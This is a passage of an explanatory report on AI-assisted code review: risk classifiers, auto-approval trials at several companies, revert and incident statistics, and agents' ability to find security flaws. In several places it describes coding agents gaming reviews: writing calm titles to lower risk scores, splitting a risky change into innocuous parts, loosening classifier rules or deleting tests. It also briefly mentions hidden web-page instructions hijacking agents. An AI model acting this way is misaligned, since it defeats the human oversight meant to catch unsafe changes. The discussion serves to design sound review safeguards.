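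The paper's figures can't establish this. It gives no approval rate from before the change and no statistical test of the difference. The revert and incident rates cover all 535,000 changes, from both before and after the threshold was relaxed, so they might have looked low even if incidents had doubled afterward. Meta was also adding new sources and adjusting its models over the same period. A more useful figure would be the incident rate among changes scored between P25 and P50, the ones the new threshold let in.

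The paper also reports that RADAR reduced the median time from submitting a change to closing it by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100 per cent reduction would bring the time to zero. The figure may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330 per cent longer, in which case RADAR cut the time by about 77 per cent, but the paper doesn't give the times. It reports that the time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35 per cent. Selection also affects these figures, because a simple change would probably get through human review quickly too.

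### When a risky change looks safe

No risk threshold catches every dangerous change. In the test by Abreu and colleagues, the half of changes rated safer still caused about 35 of the 305 incidents. Adams and colleagues give a setting that flags a tenth of changes and misses 40 per cent of those that cause incidents.

Small edits with a wide reach are an obvious source of such errors. A change to a default timeout is short and simple, so it is easy to mistake for routine maintenance. The script that deletes the shop's column may also be one line with no bug, so a model that looks for faulty code would find nothing wrong.

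A model trained on past incidents learns which changes used to cause trouble, so it may underrate a new kind of failure. Abreu and colleagues warn that their models may get worse over time and need retraining. Their training data came from 2022 and 2023, before agents wrote much of Meta's code, and agents may make different mistakes. Also, if a change is blocked because of its risk score, nobody finds out whether it would have caused an incident, and the next model can't learn from it.

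A risk score for code is also a poor guide to changes in configuration, the settings that control how a running program behaves. Meta describes configuration changes as another large cause of incidents and has built separate models for them. A team that automates approval for code should check that changes to settings files can't be approved the same way.

A reassuring description can distort a risk score as well as mislead an evaluator agent. Meta's language model reads the title and test plan as well as the code, so a coding agent that writes a calm title and a long, plausible plan might lower the change's risk score without making the change safer. This can happen without anyone intending it, because authors who learn which descriptions get changes through will write more of them.

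### One risky change in several harmless parts

When its screen flags a large change, Meta advises the author to submit "incremental smaller changes". This helps human readers, but a classifier that judges each change separately may miss a risk that arises only when the changes are combined.

Suppose the shop's coding agent splits the session-token change into three parts. The first adds a renewal function that nothing calls yet, the second edits one line so that the login check calls it, and the third deletes the old expiry code, which is now dead code. The first and third parts look safe by RADAR's criteria, and the second is tiny. The fault that lets a session survive a logout does not appear in any of the descriptions, and a reviewer who receives only the second part may not think to look for it.

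None of these papers measures how often this happens, but a trial at Meta illustrates how hard it is to tell real improvement from a better score. Paraspatki and colleagues randomly divided 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5 per cent into two groups. In one group, Meta added a recommended reviewer and showed the author a warning before the merge, which the author could override by giving a reason. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold was 9.56 per cent higher in this group, and authors abandoned 13 per cent more of their changes. Reviewers wrote about 6 per cent more comments, and the time from submission to completion rose by less than half a per cent.

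Assignment was random, so the extra reviewer and the warning almost certainly caused these differences. But the trial measured scores and activity, not incidents. Some authors may have made their code safer, while others may have written a longer test plan, moved part of the work into another change, or resubmitted an abandoned change in pieces.

Judging related changes together would partly solve this. The shop could have its classifier read the combined edits for each task, or compare the code about to go live with the version already running. It could also give every part of a task the same rating as its riskiest part. That would send some harmless changes to a person, but the person would see the whole task.

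### Checking the classifier

Before trusting a classifier, a team can run it on past changes that caused incidents and count how many it labels safe. The test changes should be more recent than anything the classifier learned from. A small team will have few incidents to test with, but even five are informative if the classifier labels two of them safe.

Once the classifier is in use, people can read a random sample of the changes it labels safe, ideally without knowing the label. Like random comprehension audits, these samples can easily miss rare problems. If one in every 1,000 of these changes is dangerous, a team would have to read about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, and the reader might still miss the fault. The team therefore also needs to record the label of every change that it later reverts or that leads to an incident. At Meta, a single incident immediately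 blocks a runbook from RADAR for at least 60 days.

Explanations might help people notice a wrong label, but they are not yet reliable. Liu and colleagues used the risk model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly it draws on each part of its input, to highlight the blocks of code that most influenced the score. In 54 per cent of cases, the top two blocks included a line that experts blamed for the outage, and a developer had to read about a quarter of the changed lines to see those blocks. The test set was probably small, because most of the reported percentages are multiples of one 26th. When Meta showed the highlights to developers, 48 of the 55 responses were negative. Developers complained that the tool highlighted test files and standard code. The highlighted code could also be code that lowered the risk score.

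Changes whose risk is uncertain should get more review. Kamalı and colleagues propose that a risk report state low confidence when a file has little history, and a team can treat a change to such a file as risky until someone has looked at it. The team should also require a person to approve edits to the classifier's instructions, the thresholds and the list of protected paths. Otherwise a coding agent could loosen the rules in one routine-looking change and benefit from the looser rules in the next.

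## What happens to speed and reliability when routine changes merge without a human reader?

Labeling a change low-risk saves reviewers' time only if the team lets it merge without human review. Several software companies that tried this published figures reporting that their changes merged much sooner and that few of the unread ones caused visible problems. The figures for speed are more convincing than those for reliability, because routine changes seldom fail and some failures take months to appear.

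### Vercel's trial

Vercel keeps its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and customer dashboard in one large codebase, which receives more than 400 changes a week. Before the trial, a person had to approve each change. Phamous and colleagues report that changes took an average of 29 hours to merge once they were ready for review. Reviewers approved more than half of the changes without a comment, and approved 18 per cent in under five minutes.

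The classifier, which runs on Google's Gemini model, reads each change's title, description and edited lines. It labels changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure as high-risk. It labels changes to styling, tests and documentation, refactoring, and new features that are still switched off as low-risk. The model has to quote lines from the change before it chooses a label, so that the label is based on the code rather than the title. If it finds no sign of risk, it chooses "low".

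Vercel's engineers tuned the model to err toward "high", since a wrong "high" leads only to one unnecessary review. It labelled 92 per cent of security changes high-risk and the rest, about one in twelve, low-risk. Under two fixed rules that override the model, a person must approve any change to 100 or more files and any change to files that have a code owner. Changes from first-time contributors never qualify for auto-approval.

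In the first stage, which lasted about three weeks, the labels had no effect while engineers corrected the model's instructions. In the second, the agent posted each label with its reasons, and developers could report mistakes. In the third, it approved low-risk changes, although authors could still ask a colleague for a review. Vercel would have ended the trial if reverts (usually 1.7 per cent of changes) or rollbacks of the running site had tripled, or if developers had turned against it.

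The average time to merge fell from 29 to 10.9 hours. The median was half an hour for changes that skipped review and 2.3 hours for reviewed changes. Since the old average was far above these medians, a minority of very long waits probably caused much of the delay.

High-risk changes benefited too. Reviewers handled just over 5 changes a week, down from 13, and large high-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7. Reviewers raised security concerns on 27.2 per cent of high-risk changes, up from 6.3 per cent. They may have read more carefully because they had fewer changes to review, but the agent had also begun to post a warning on each high-risk change, which would have prompted them to look for security problems.

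### What zero reverts in 671 can show

During the third stage, Vercel merged 671 low-risk changes without human review and reverted none of them. It reverted 2 of the 513 low-risk changes that a person did review, or 0.39 per cent. If the unreviewed changes had the same revert rate, the chance of no reverts would be (1 − 2/513)⁶⁷¹, or about 7 per cent. The result is slightly better than expected, but luck could easily explain it.

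The reviewed group's revert rate is also uncertain, because it is based on two reverts. If review had no effect and the reverts were distributed at random among all 1,184 changes, both would be in the reviewed group about 19 per cent of the time. So the trial provides no evidence that skipping review did harm, and too little evidence to conclude that it made changes safer.

Vercel's data don't rule out a small harm from skipping human review. The company calculated that the true revert rate of the unreviewed changes could be as high as 0.6 per cent, about one and a half times the reviewed group's rate. That was still below its safety limit of 1 per cent.

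The two groups also differed from the start, because authors chose whether to ask for a review. Authors were probably more likely to ask when they felt unsure about a change, which would leave the safest changes unreviewed. Those changes should have fewer reverts even if review catches some faults, so the comparison could hide a real benefit of review.

Random assignment would solve this, but the trial would have to be large because reverts are so rare. Each group would need about 5,800 changes to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the revert rate from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent. Collecting that many changes from Vercel's codebase would take around seven months, even if every change were low-risk.

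Rollbacks fell from 2.8 to 1.9 a week, and Vercel traced none of the rollbacks during the trial to an auto-approved change. The only one that involved an incident followed an edit to the code that redirects visitors from one address to another. The classifier had labelled this edit high-risk, and a person had then reviewed, approved and merged it. One case is too few to judge Vercel's reviewers, but it shows that human review doesn't always stop a dangerous change.

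The finding that 52 per cent of reviews produced nothing does not show that the old review rule was "theater", as Phamous and colleagues call it, because a careful reviewer who finds no fault may also leave no comment. The low revert and incident rates that Adams and colleagues report for RADAR don't settle the question either, because RADAR selects changes that already look safe.

### A company that set out to double its output

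Vercel's trial covers a short period in one codebase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, July 2026, later revised) covers 28 months at an entire company, an unnamed mid-sized seller of business software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged changes per engineer within a year. The company paid for coding tools and didn't limit their use, so the results probably show what is possible under good conditions, not what is typical.

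The data cover 196,212 changes and 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI in different months, so the researchers could compare the change in each developer's monthly output after starting with the change over the same months for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This method, staggered difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone at once, such as a holiday or the new target, but not the effect of other habits a developer changed when they started using AI.

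Output per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 changes a month. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI, most of which came gradually as developers used the tools more. The changes did not get smaller, so developers had not simply split their work into more pieces.

The number of changes grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The table shows how review changed over the period.

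| Share of changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Silent approval only | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

By the end, nearly a third of changes had no human review. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment about doubled.

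In 2025, the time from first edit to merge rose to at least 66 hours for the slowest tenth of merged changes, then fell in early 2026. For changes that received a written human review, the same measure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The company recovered its speed by merging more changes without careful human review.

Reverts fell slightly as a share of all changes across the company, and their share didn't rise when individual developers adopted AI. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, but total changes per developer rose by a factor of 1.8.

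He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair their AI-written work. Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same codebase within a week of merging a change the company had labelled AI-written than after merging their other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit new features, so the increase in bug fixes mostly reflected more activity overall.

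The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but say they can't rule out slower damage. Reverts and quick fixes miss many defects, and the company may have labelled its safer changes as AI-written. Fast growth can also make the revert share look too low. Reverts come after the changes they undo, so a growing company divides the reverts from an earlier, smaller batch of changes by this month's larger total.

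The study also doesn't isolate the effect of auto-approval, because the company introduced it only late in the period, after moving much of its review to AI. The steady revert share therefore comes mostly from a time when reviewers were reading less closely, and only partly from a time when nobody read certain changes.

### Why the queue grows and shrinks so quickly

Removing some changes from the review queue can shorten the wait far more than one might expect. Suppose one reviewer can handle an average of 10 changes a day, but the changes arrive at random times and some take longer to read than others. Even with spare capacity, the reviewer will sometimes have a queue, because several changes may arrive together or one may take all morning.

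In the standard model of a review queue, a change takes an average of 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals) days from submission to the end of review, where capacity and arrivals are measured in changes per day.

| Changes reaching the reviewer per day | Calculation | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 ÷ (10 − 8) | half a day |
| 9.5 | 1 ÷ (10 − 9.5) | 2 days |
| 5.7 (9.5 with 40% diverted) | 1 ÷ (10 − 5.7) | about a quarter of a day |

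If a reviewer can handle 10 changes a day, going from 8 to 9.5 arrivals a day adds less than a fifth to the work but quadruples the average time from submission to the end of review, because spare capacity shrinks from 2 changes a day to 0.5. If an evaluator agent then takes 40 per cent of the changes, the reviewer's spare capacity grows to 4.3 a day and the average time falls by almost nine tenths. If 10 or more changes a day reach the reviewer, the queue never stabilises.

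The last row is somewhat optimistic, because the changes an agent may approve are often the quick ones. If they take half as long to review as the average change, the reviewer could handle only about 7.5 of the remaining changes a day, and the average time would be a little over half a day, which is still much better than two days.

Faster merging may also encourage developers to submit more changes. If 40 per cent of changes skip human review and reviewers can handle 10 a day, total arrivals could grow from 9.5 to about 15.8 a day before the wait returned to two days. A team that uses coding agents heavily could reach that level within months.

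Real teams have several reviewers, who can choose what to read first and put off the hardest changes, so the model isn't a reliable way to predict a particular team's waiting times. But it does explain why review can seem manageable for years and then become a bottleneck within a few months. When changes arrive faster than reviewers can read them, a team has to let them pile up, read them less carefully or leave some unread. The company that He and colleagues studied did all three.

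### Assembled and the large changes

Code reviews slowed at Assembled, which sells customer support software, after its developers adopted coding agents. In *Code review bottlenecks* (2026), John Wang, its chief technology officer, reports that the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours in December 2025 to over 16 hours in May 2026. Developers were writing many more changes but merging only slightly more. The changes had also become 2.5 times as large, and a single project could leave 20 of them waiting in a row.

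The company first let an agent approve changes that only edited tests, but these were too few to matter. It then built a broader system in which an agent using an OpenAI model and another using an Anthropic model review each change separately. A third agent reads both reviews and applies the company's approval policy. The policy excludes changes of 1,000 lines or more, new architectural patterns, and risky areas such as authentication, billing and permissions. It also requires a good description and evidence that the change works, such as a screenshot or video. The median review takes eight minutes, and each attempt costs about $3.57.

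After the rollout, Assembled merged 2.4 times as many changes as before it adopted agents. The share of merges approved by the evaluator grew to 43 per cent over three weeks. If that share applies to the whole 2.4-fold total, the evaluator accounted for much of the increase, but people also approved about 1.4 times as many changes as before.

The number of merged changes with 600 lines or more rose 3.5-fold, even though the evaluator seldom approved them. Wang thinks this is because reviewers need concentration as well as time, and small, conventional changes no longer interrupted them all day. Reviewers also knew that any change that reached them needed attention. The queue model offers a simpler explanation, which is that each small change that leaves the queue frees capacity for the large ones.

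Agents also write longer changes than people do, so part of the increase may simply come from developers submitting more large changes. More large changes merged, but each one didn't necessarily merge sooner. The wait for the slowest tenth of large changes held steady, although reviewers were handling far more of them.

Developers adapted to the policy by attaching test evidence more often and breaking large changes into smaller ones that were more likely to qualify. Wang considers this an improvement, and it probably is for human readers. But splitting changes also makes it easier to miss a risk spread across several of them. Wang saw a related danger in a loose policy, which would lead people to send work to the evaluator because it didn't look closely. If the policy was too strict, they tried it twice and gave up.

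Reverts stayed at 0.8 per cent of changes, and weekly bug reports fell by 27 per cent. Wang cautions that the period was too short to be conclusive, because users often report bugs late. The rollout was not a randomised trial, so other improvements at the company may explain part of the fall in bug reports.

### Shorter accounts from other companies

Other companies report similar gains in speed, with less evidence about reliability. Bates, in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, describes a system at Customer.io, which makes messaging software. An agent approves over 60 per cent of the company's changes, and these merge in a median of 33 minutes, compared with 3.5 hours for all changes before the system was introduced. More than 500 such changes in three months caused no incidents, but this is weak evidence that the agent's checks improve reliability. At the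 outage rate Meta reports, about two in a thousand, 500 ordinary changes would cause only one outage on average. Choosing safer changes would lower that further, so zero is the most likely result even if the agent's checks add no protection.

High-risk changes at Customer.io took about a day to approve, longer than the old median for all changes. This doesn't prove that high-risk approvals slowed down, because the old median included easy changes. But Vercel's faster handling of difficult changes isn't guaranteed elsewhere.

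The most dramatic figures come from Ona, which sells automated review. Stark (2026) reports in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* that the median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to under 4 minutes. A team of about the same size merged 4,149 changes in four weeks, up from 1,316 in the previous four. A person still had to press the merge button, so the time saved came from the approval alone. Ona also changed how it assigned reviewers at the same time. Stark gives no figures for reverts or incidents, so readers can't tell whether the extra changes were as sound as the earlier ones.

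Rewind, which backs up business data, reports that about 40 per cent of its changes qualify for approval by an agent alone, with no reverts or incidents so far. North (2026) acknowledges in *Review is the bottleneck now* that these are early numbers. They cover two weeks, and the agent's verdicts had no effect during the first. Many of the qualifying changes were one-line updates to a new version of an internal library, which the library's own tests had already covered.

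Speed figures like these can also reflect which changes go unreviewed. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that, in public projects, 80 per cent of merged agent-written changes with no review or comment had merged within six minutes. Those with a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Some of the unreviewed changes would have merged quickly under any review rule, because they were simple or because the author also ran the project.

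By contrast, the software company Honeycomb had no auto-approval. *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74 as developers delegated more work to agents. Honeycomb averaged about 18.5 incidents a quarter in 2024. It had 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second, which is 2.9 times the 2024 average. The company attributes the rise in incidents to the larger number of changes and says that none of the failures was spectacular.

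Incidents at Honeycomb grew roughly in line with the number of changes, even with human approval. If a team doubles its output and each change is as safe as before, its users will experience twice as many failures. The same applies to a team that adopts auto-approval, so a steady revert rate is good news only if the team can handle more reverts.

Some figures suggest that each change is also becoming less safe. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. As teams moved from low to high AI use, incidents per change more than tripled. Reviews also took much longer, and several other factors may have changed in those teams, so the data don't establish that missing or hurried reviews caused the incidents. But they do make it harder to assume that the steady rates at Vercel and Assembled are normal.

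### What revert rates miss

A revert requires someone to notice a fault, trace it to a change and decide to undo that change. Developers often write a fix instead, especially if other code has come to depend on the faulty change. *ReDef* (2025) found that reverts made up about 13 per cent of fix-related edits in 22 software projects. A team that counts only reverts may therefore overlook most of its defects.

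Some defects also take a long time to cause damage. Suppose a routine code cleanup at the web shop stops the server from deleting expired session records. Nothing breaks that week, but four months later so many records have built up that logins slow down, and a developer writes a new change to clear them. The original cleanup never counts as a revert, and the trial that allowed it to merge unread ended long ago.

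*Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction*, a 2018 paper on the Linux operating system, reports that when developers reverted an ordinary patch, they did so after a median of 60 days. A company that deploys every day should notice many faults sooner, but a count that stops after two or three weeks, as in the early figures from Rewind and Assembled, would have missed more than half of the Linux reverts.

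Counting later fixes catches some problems that counting reverts misses. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) searched public projects for changes that repaired a merged change within 30 days. They used a language model to check each candidate, and people confirmed 90 per cent of a sample of the repairs it identified. Of the agent-written changes, 3.7 per cent needed such a fix, compared with 2.3 per cent of the human-written ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent-written changes, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 2.4. Half of the fixes came after the first week.

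Which agent looks safest can depend on whether a team measures reverts or later fixes. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed merged changes from an overlapping collection of public projects for 90 days. Changes by OpenAI's Codex had a revert rate of 6.1 per cent, the lowest among the agents and about half the human rate of 11.5 per cent. In the other study, however, Codex had the highest rate of later fixes among the five agents, at 5.5 per cent.

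Part of the disagreement comes from how the two studies count reverts. For each change, Kraishan took the file it altered most and searched the messages on later edits to that file for mentions of a revert. This method can include reverts of other changes to the same file, and it misses faults that someone rewrote without mentioning a revert. It may also help explain why the human revert rate is so much higher than Vercel's normal 1.7 per cent. Revert rates from different sources are hard to compare unless they use the same definition and follow changes for the same length of time.

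Reverts don't reflect added maintenance work. If an agent writes a function that duplicates an existing one, the program still works, and nobody has a reason to undo the change. But developers later have to fix the same bug in two places. GitHub's guide to reviewing agents' changes cites January 2026 research that found more of this redundancy in agent-written code than in human-written code.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracked such problems, known as technical debt, through 302,600 AI-written edits in 6,299 codebases and concluded that AI coding assistants have hidden maintenance costs. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 22.7 per cent of the issues that agents introduced and automatic code checkers detected remained in the latest version of the code.

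Other studies found no extra maintenance burden from agent-written code. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) followed 508 agent-written files and 508 human-written ones for at least six months. Developers and agents edited the agent-written files 1,543 times and the human-written files 1,695 times. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs to the changes that introduced them and found that agents' changes introduced bugs slightly less often than people's did. But a low number of edits is hard to interpret, because developers may leave a file alone if it works well, if nobody uses it, or if nobody understands it well enough to change it.

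All of these studies compare code written by agents with code written by people. None compares changes that a person read with similar changes that nobody read, so they can't show how much maintenance a human reviewer would have prevented. A reviewer who knows the codebase might have pointed out the existing function, but one who approved the change without comment after three minutes probably wouldn't have.

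Lost understanding is even harder to detect. At Vercel, each reviewer now looks at about eight fewer changes by colleagues every week. Some of this loss is voluntary, since people may still review low-risk changes and did review 43 per cent of them. Phamous and colleagues say that some teams do this to share knowledge, but 70 per cent of those reviews had no comments, so it is unclear how much anyone learned from them.

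If understanding does decline, the first sign would probably be slower repairs. A company could check by comparing repair times for code merged with and without human review. Neither Vercel nor Assembled has published such a comparison.

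## Who should review security-sensitive changes?

Vercel and Assembled let agents approve routine changes but require a person for changes to authentication and payments. These changes are security-sensitive, meaning a mistake could let someone see or do something the system's owner didn't intend. The table lists seven kinds of security-sensitive change, each with a fault it might introduce at the web shop.

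| What the change touches | A fault it could introduce |
|---|---|
| Login and permissions | A customer opens someone else's order by editing the number in the web address |
| Secrets, such as passwords and access keys | The key to the shop's payment account ends up in a log that every employee can read |
| Payments | A customer collects the same refund twice |
| Input from strangers, such as forms and uploads | An uploaded file overwrites part of the shop's own software |
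| Cryptography | The server accepts a forged login token |
| Dependencies (libraries written by others) | A new library brings a publicly known vulnerability with it |
| Tests and review rules | An agent deletes the test for logout, and the next fault there merges unnoticed |

The last row also covers the evaluator agent's instructions and the list of folders that need a human approver.

A file's location doesn't always show whether a change to it is security-sensitive. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, traced confirmed vulnerabilities in Airbnb's software to the changes that introduced them. They report that permission faults often enter through small edits, such as a changed parameter, an added library or a new switch for an unfinished feature. Sometimes one change added vulnerable code behind a switch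 and a later change turned the switch on, so neither was dangerous alone. A rule that protects only the login folder would miss such changes.

### Why tests miss these faults and attackers find them

Most tests check that a program does what its users want. A program with a security fault usually still does all of that, but it also allows something it shouldn't. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document importer that handles ordinary archives correctly but lets a specially crafted one write files outside its own folder.

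How often a fault occurs in ordinary use is also a poor guide to the harm it can do, because an attacker can try to trigger it deliberately. Suppose one logout in 100,000 at the web shop fails to end the session because a renewal request arrives at the same moment. In ordinary use this might happen a few times a year and harm nobody, but an attacker who has copied a customer's token could keep sending renewal requests until one coincides with the logout.

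An attack may not cause a visible failure, so the low revert and incident rates that companies report for auto-approved changes are weak evidence that those changes are secure.

### Vulnerability rates in AI-written code

Published rates of security flaws in AI-written code vary widely, mostly because researchers measure different things. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a scan of 7,703 AI-written files in public GitHub projects, in which 12.1 per cent of the files had at least one detectable weakness and Python had the highest rates. It also cites a 45 per cent failure rate for AI-written samples in security tests, but that figure comes from Veracode, which sells security testing. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave seven models 500 prompts each and found vulnerabilities in 55.8 per cent of the answers on average. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are well behind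 current models.

Wu's team, from the National University of Singapore and Alibaba, tested newer models on 450 programming tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the code should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it. The six agents produced working code for 74 to 91 per cent of the tasks, but the best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1 per cent.

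Every task concerned a place where a real project had once had a vulnerability, and Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases, so the result doesn't mean that three-quarters of ordinary AI-written code is vulnerable. Alibaba also makes Qwen, which helped to write the tests and was one of the models tested, finishing in the middle of the ranking. The figures do show that models asked for working code often don't produce secure code, even at their highest effort setting.

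The code already in a project also strongly affects how often agents write secure code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects, each in one version where similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and another where it was vulnerable. All five agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote secure code less often when the similar code was vulnerable, by 25 to 49 percentage points. The average gap was only about 8 points when agents built new web applications next to existing ones that they didn't need to read.

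Telling the agents to follow the project's style widened the gap. Telling them to be careful with existing code only partly closed it in the C and C++ projects. A capable agent could therefore write a faulty login check for the web shop by repeating a fault in an older check.

The same experiment gives a good reason for a separate review step. When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents whether their vulnerable code contained any bugs, the agents identified the vulnerability in 64 to 76 per cent of cases. They had warned of it in at most 12 per cent of cases when they first submitted the code. The researchers asked this question only about vulnerable code, so the result doesn't show how often the agents would report bugs in sound code.

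None of these tests had people write the same code. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri cite a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues in which developers with AI assistants introduced more security bugs than those without, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Assistants were much weaker then, so the second finding may be more likely than the first to still hold.

### How many vulnerabilities agents find in changes

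In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), Yang, Yang and colleagues had agents review 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. (This is a different team from the one that created the benchmark of 1,000 review tasks.) The agents could read the whole codebase, and a finding counted only if it explained what caused the vulnerability. The table shows some of the results.

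| Reviewer | Vulnerabilities found | Estimated cost per review |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | $0.60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | $0.74 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's Codex Security | 47.5% | $3.74 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | $3.33 |

The differences between the top three could be due to chance. Opus 5.5 also judged the reviews, though another Claude model agreed with 97 per cent of its verdicts. Even combined, the eight models tested missed 23 of the vulnerabilities.

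Specialized security software helped one model and hurt another. Codex Security made GPT-5.6 Sol more likely to report nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points on the changes it finished reviewing, at about ten times the median cost. With the harness, Opus 5.5 found all ten vulnerabilities that depended on the timing of simultaneous operations, while no agent without it found more than six. The more expensive review may therefore be justified for changes that could contain a fault like the one in the session-token change, although ten cases is a small sample.

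Detection rates were lower at Airbnb, where Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri tested older models on 40 changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into the company's software. GPT-5.5 found 52.5 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 32.5 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 found 17.5 per cent. On 12 of the 40 changes, Opus 4.7 opened no files and reported no vulnerabilities. Most of these were the kind of small edits that introduce permission faults.

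The prompt may explain part of the low score. It came from Airbnb's working review system and included an instruction to miss a theoretical problem rather than raise a false alarm. When the researchers instead asked for a full audit of existing code, Sonnet found 71 per cent of a slightly different set of 49 vulnerabilities. A team that tunes its evaluator to avoid false alarms on routine changes should probably use different instructions for security-sensitive ones.

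### Comparing agents with people

All 265 changes in the larger test had been merged, so the projects' own reviewers had either missed the vulnerabilities or not looked for them. The best agents found about three-quarters of the vulnerabilities. This is strong evidence that agents can add to human review, but it doesn't show that they could replace it.

If a project's reviewers stop 70 of every 100 vulnerabilities before the merge, a benchmark built from merged changes would contain only the other 30, and we wouldn't know how the agents perform on the 70. The Airbnb test has the same limitation.

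Neither test measured false alarms. Yang, Yang and colleagues also had agents review repaired versions of the changes, and the judge never found that an agent had reported the repaired vulnerability as still present. But they did not count how many of the agents' other findings were wrong.

False alarms may be a serious burden. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) found many false alarms and very low accuracy, but it tested models small enough to run on a local server. The curl project, which maintains a file-transfer program, used to pay outsiders who reported vulnerabilities. According to Agarwal, it stopped after AI-generated reports pushed the share that proved real below 5 per cent. Those reports came from people hoping for a reward, so they don't show how a company's own evaluator would perform, but they do show that false reports can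 far outnumber real ones when nobody has to test a claim before sending it.

### Blocking a change for the wrong reason

An evaluator can also correctly reject a change for the wrong reason. In 68 per cent of the misses in the larger test, the agent flagged a file that contained the vulnerability but described a different problem.

*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a change that let a user supply the identifier of a saved piece of work. The program didn't check whether that work belonged to the user's project, so one customer could reach another's data. A reviewer agent blocked the change, but only because of how the browser displayed secrets. A developer who fixed only that problem and resubmitted the change would have left the data exposed.

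The researchers compared CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, with their own system on 14 changes that lacked a necessary check. Each blocked 9 of the 14, but the researchers' system identified three times as many of the actual vulnerabilities. The sample is small and the team was testing its own product, but the comparison shows how a count of blocked changes can overstate a reviewer's ability to find vulnerabilities. If the coding agent fixes whatever the evaluator reports and the evaluator then approves the result, the real vulnerability may be merged after a seemingly successful review.

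### What a fault-seeking agent does well and badly

An agent can trace untrusted input through dozens of files on every change, which few people would have the patience to do. Chen and colleagues report that their system found twelve previously undisclosed vulnerabilities in five widely used projects, each confirmed by a working demonstration.

An agent can also write an attack that shows whether a vulnerability is real. To confirm most of their test cases, Yang, Yang and colleagues ran the same attack on three versions of the code. It had to fail before the change, succeed after it and fail again once the code was repaired. A team can require its evaluator to run the same check. If the attack also works on the old version, the fault predates the change, and if it still works after the repair, the repair is incomplete.

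Security reviewers benefit from asking what an attacker could gain. At Airbnb, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet both noticed code that skipped a permission check. Sonnet called the code unconventional, while GPT-5.5 concluded that anyone could perform a privileged operation without logging in. In other cases, Sonnet saw a permission check on a neighbouring function and assumed it covered the code under review.

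All three models at Airbnb often missed the same four kinds of vulnerability:

- errors in business rules and requests that exhaust the system's resources
- known vulnerabilities in dependencies
- internal information in data sent to users
- input that passes through many services before it does harm

Dependencies are the easiest, because an ordinary scanner can compare library versions with a public list. The other three are harder, especially when the code doesn't contain the necessary facts. An agent can see that the shop's staff page shows customers' phone numbers, but not whether warehouse workers ought to see them. Wu and colleagues found that coding agents almost never avoided vulnerabilities that depended on an unstated policy.

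The shop could write down its policy on who may see what, so that an agent can check every change against it. People would then have to decide the policy once and keep it up to date, instead of remembering it in every review.

### How Anthropic secures its own code

In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes a process that begins before any code exists. Claude compares each project's design document with a catalogue of known attack methods and the company's past decisions. If Claude rates the project low-risk, the team can approve its own design.

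Claude writes about 80 per cent of Anthropic's merged code, so the company puts its security guidelines in files that the coding agents read as they work. When an agent discovers a new type of bug, the company updates these files to prevent it from recurring. Before submitting a change, the coding agent runs a security review that looks for places where an attacker's input could enter, then verifies the findings. The agents work on remote machines that can contact only approved internet addresses, which limits the damage if hidden instructions in a web page take control of an agent.

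Several agents then review the submitted change. Each uses records of past incidents to look for one narrow class of problem, and must write a proof for each finding. Conventional security scanners also check the code. Clinton says the agents don't share blind spots, but they may if they run on the same model.

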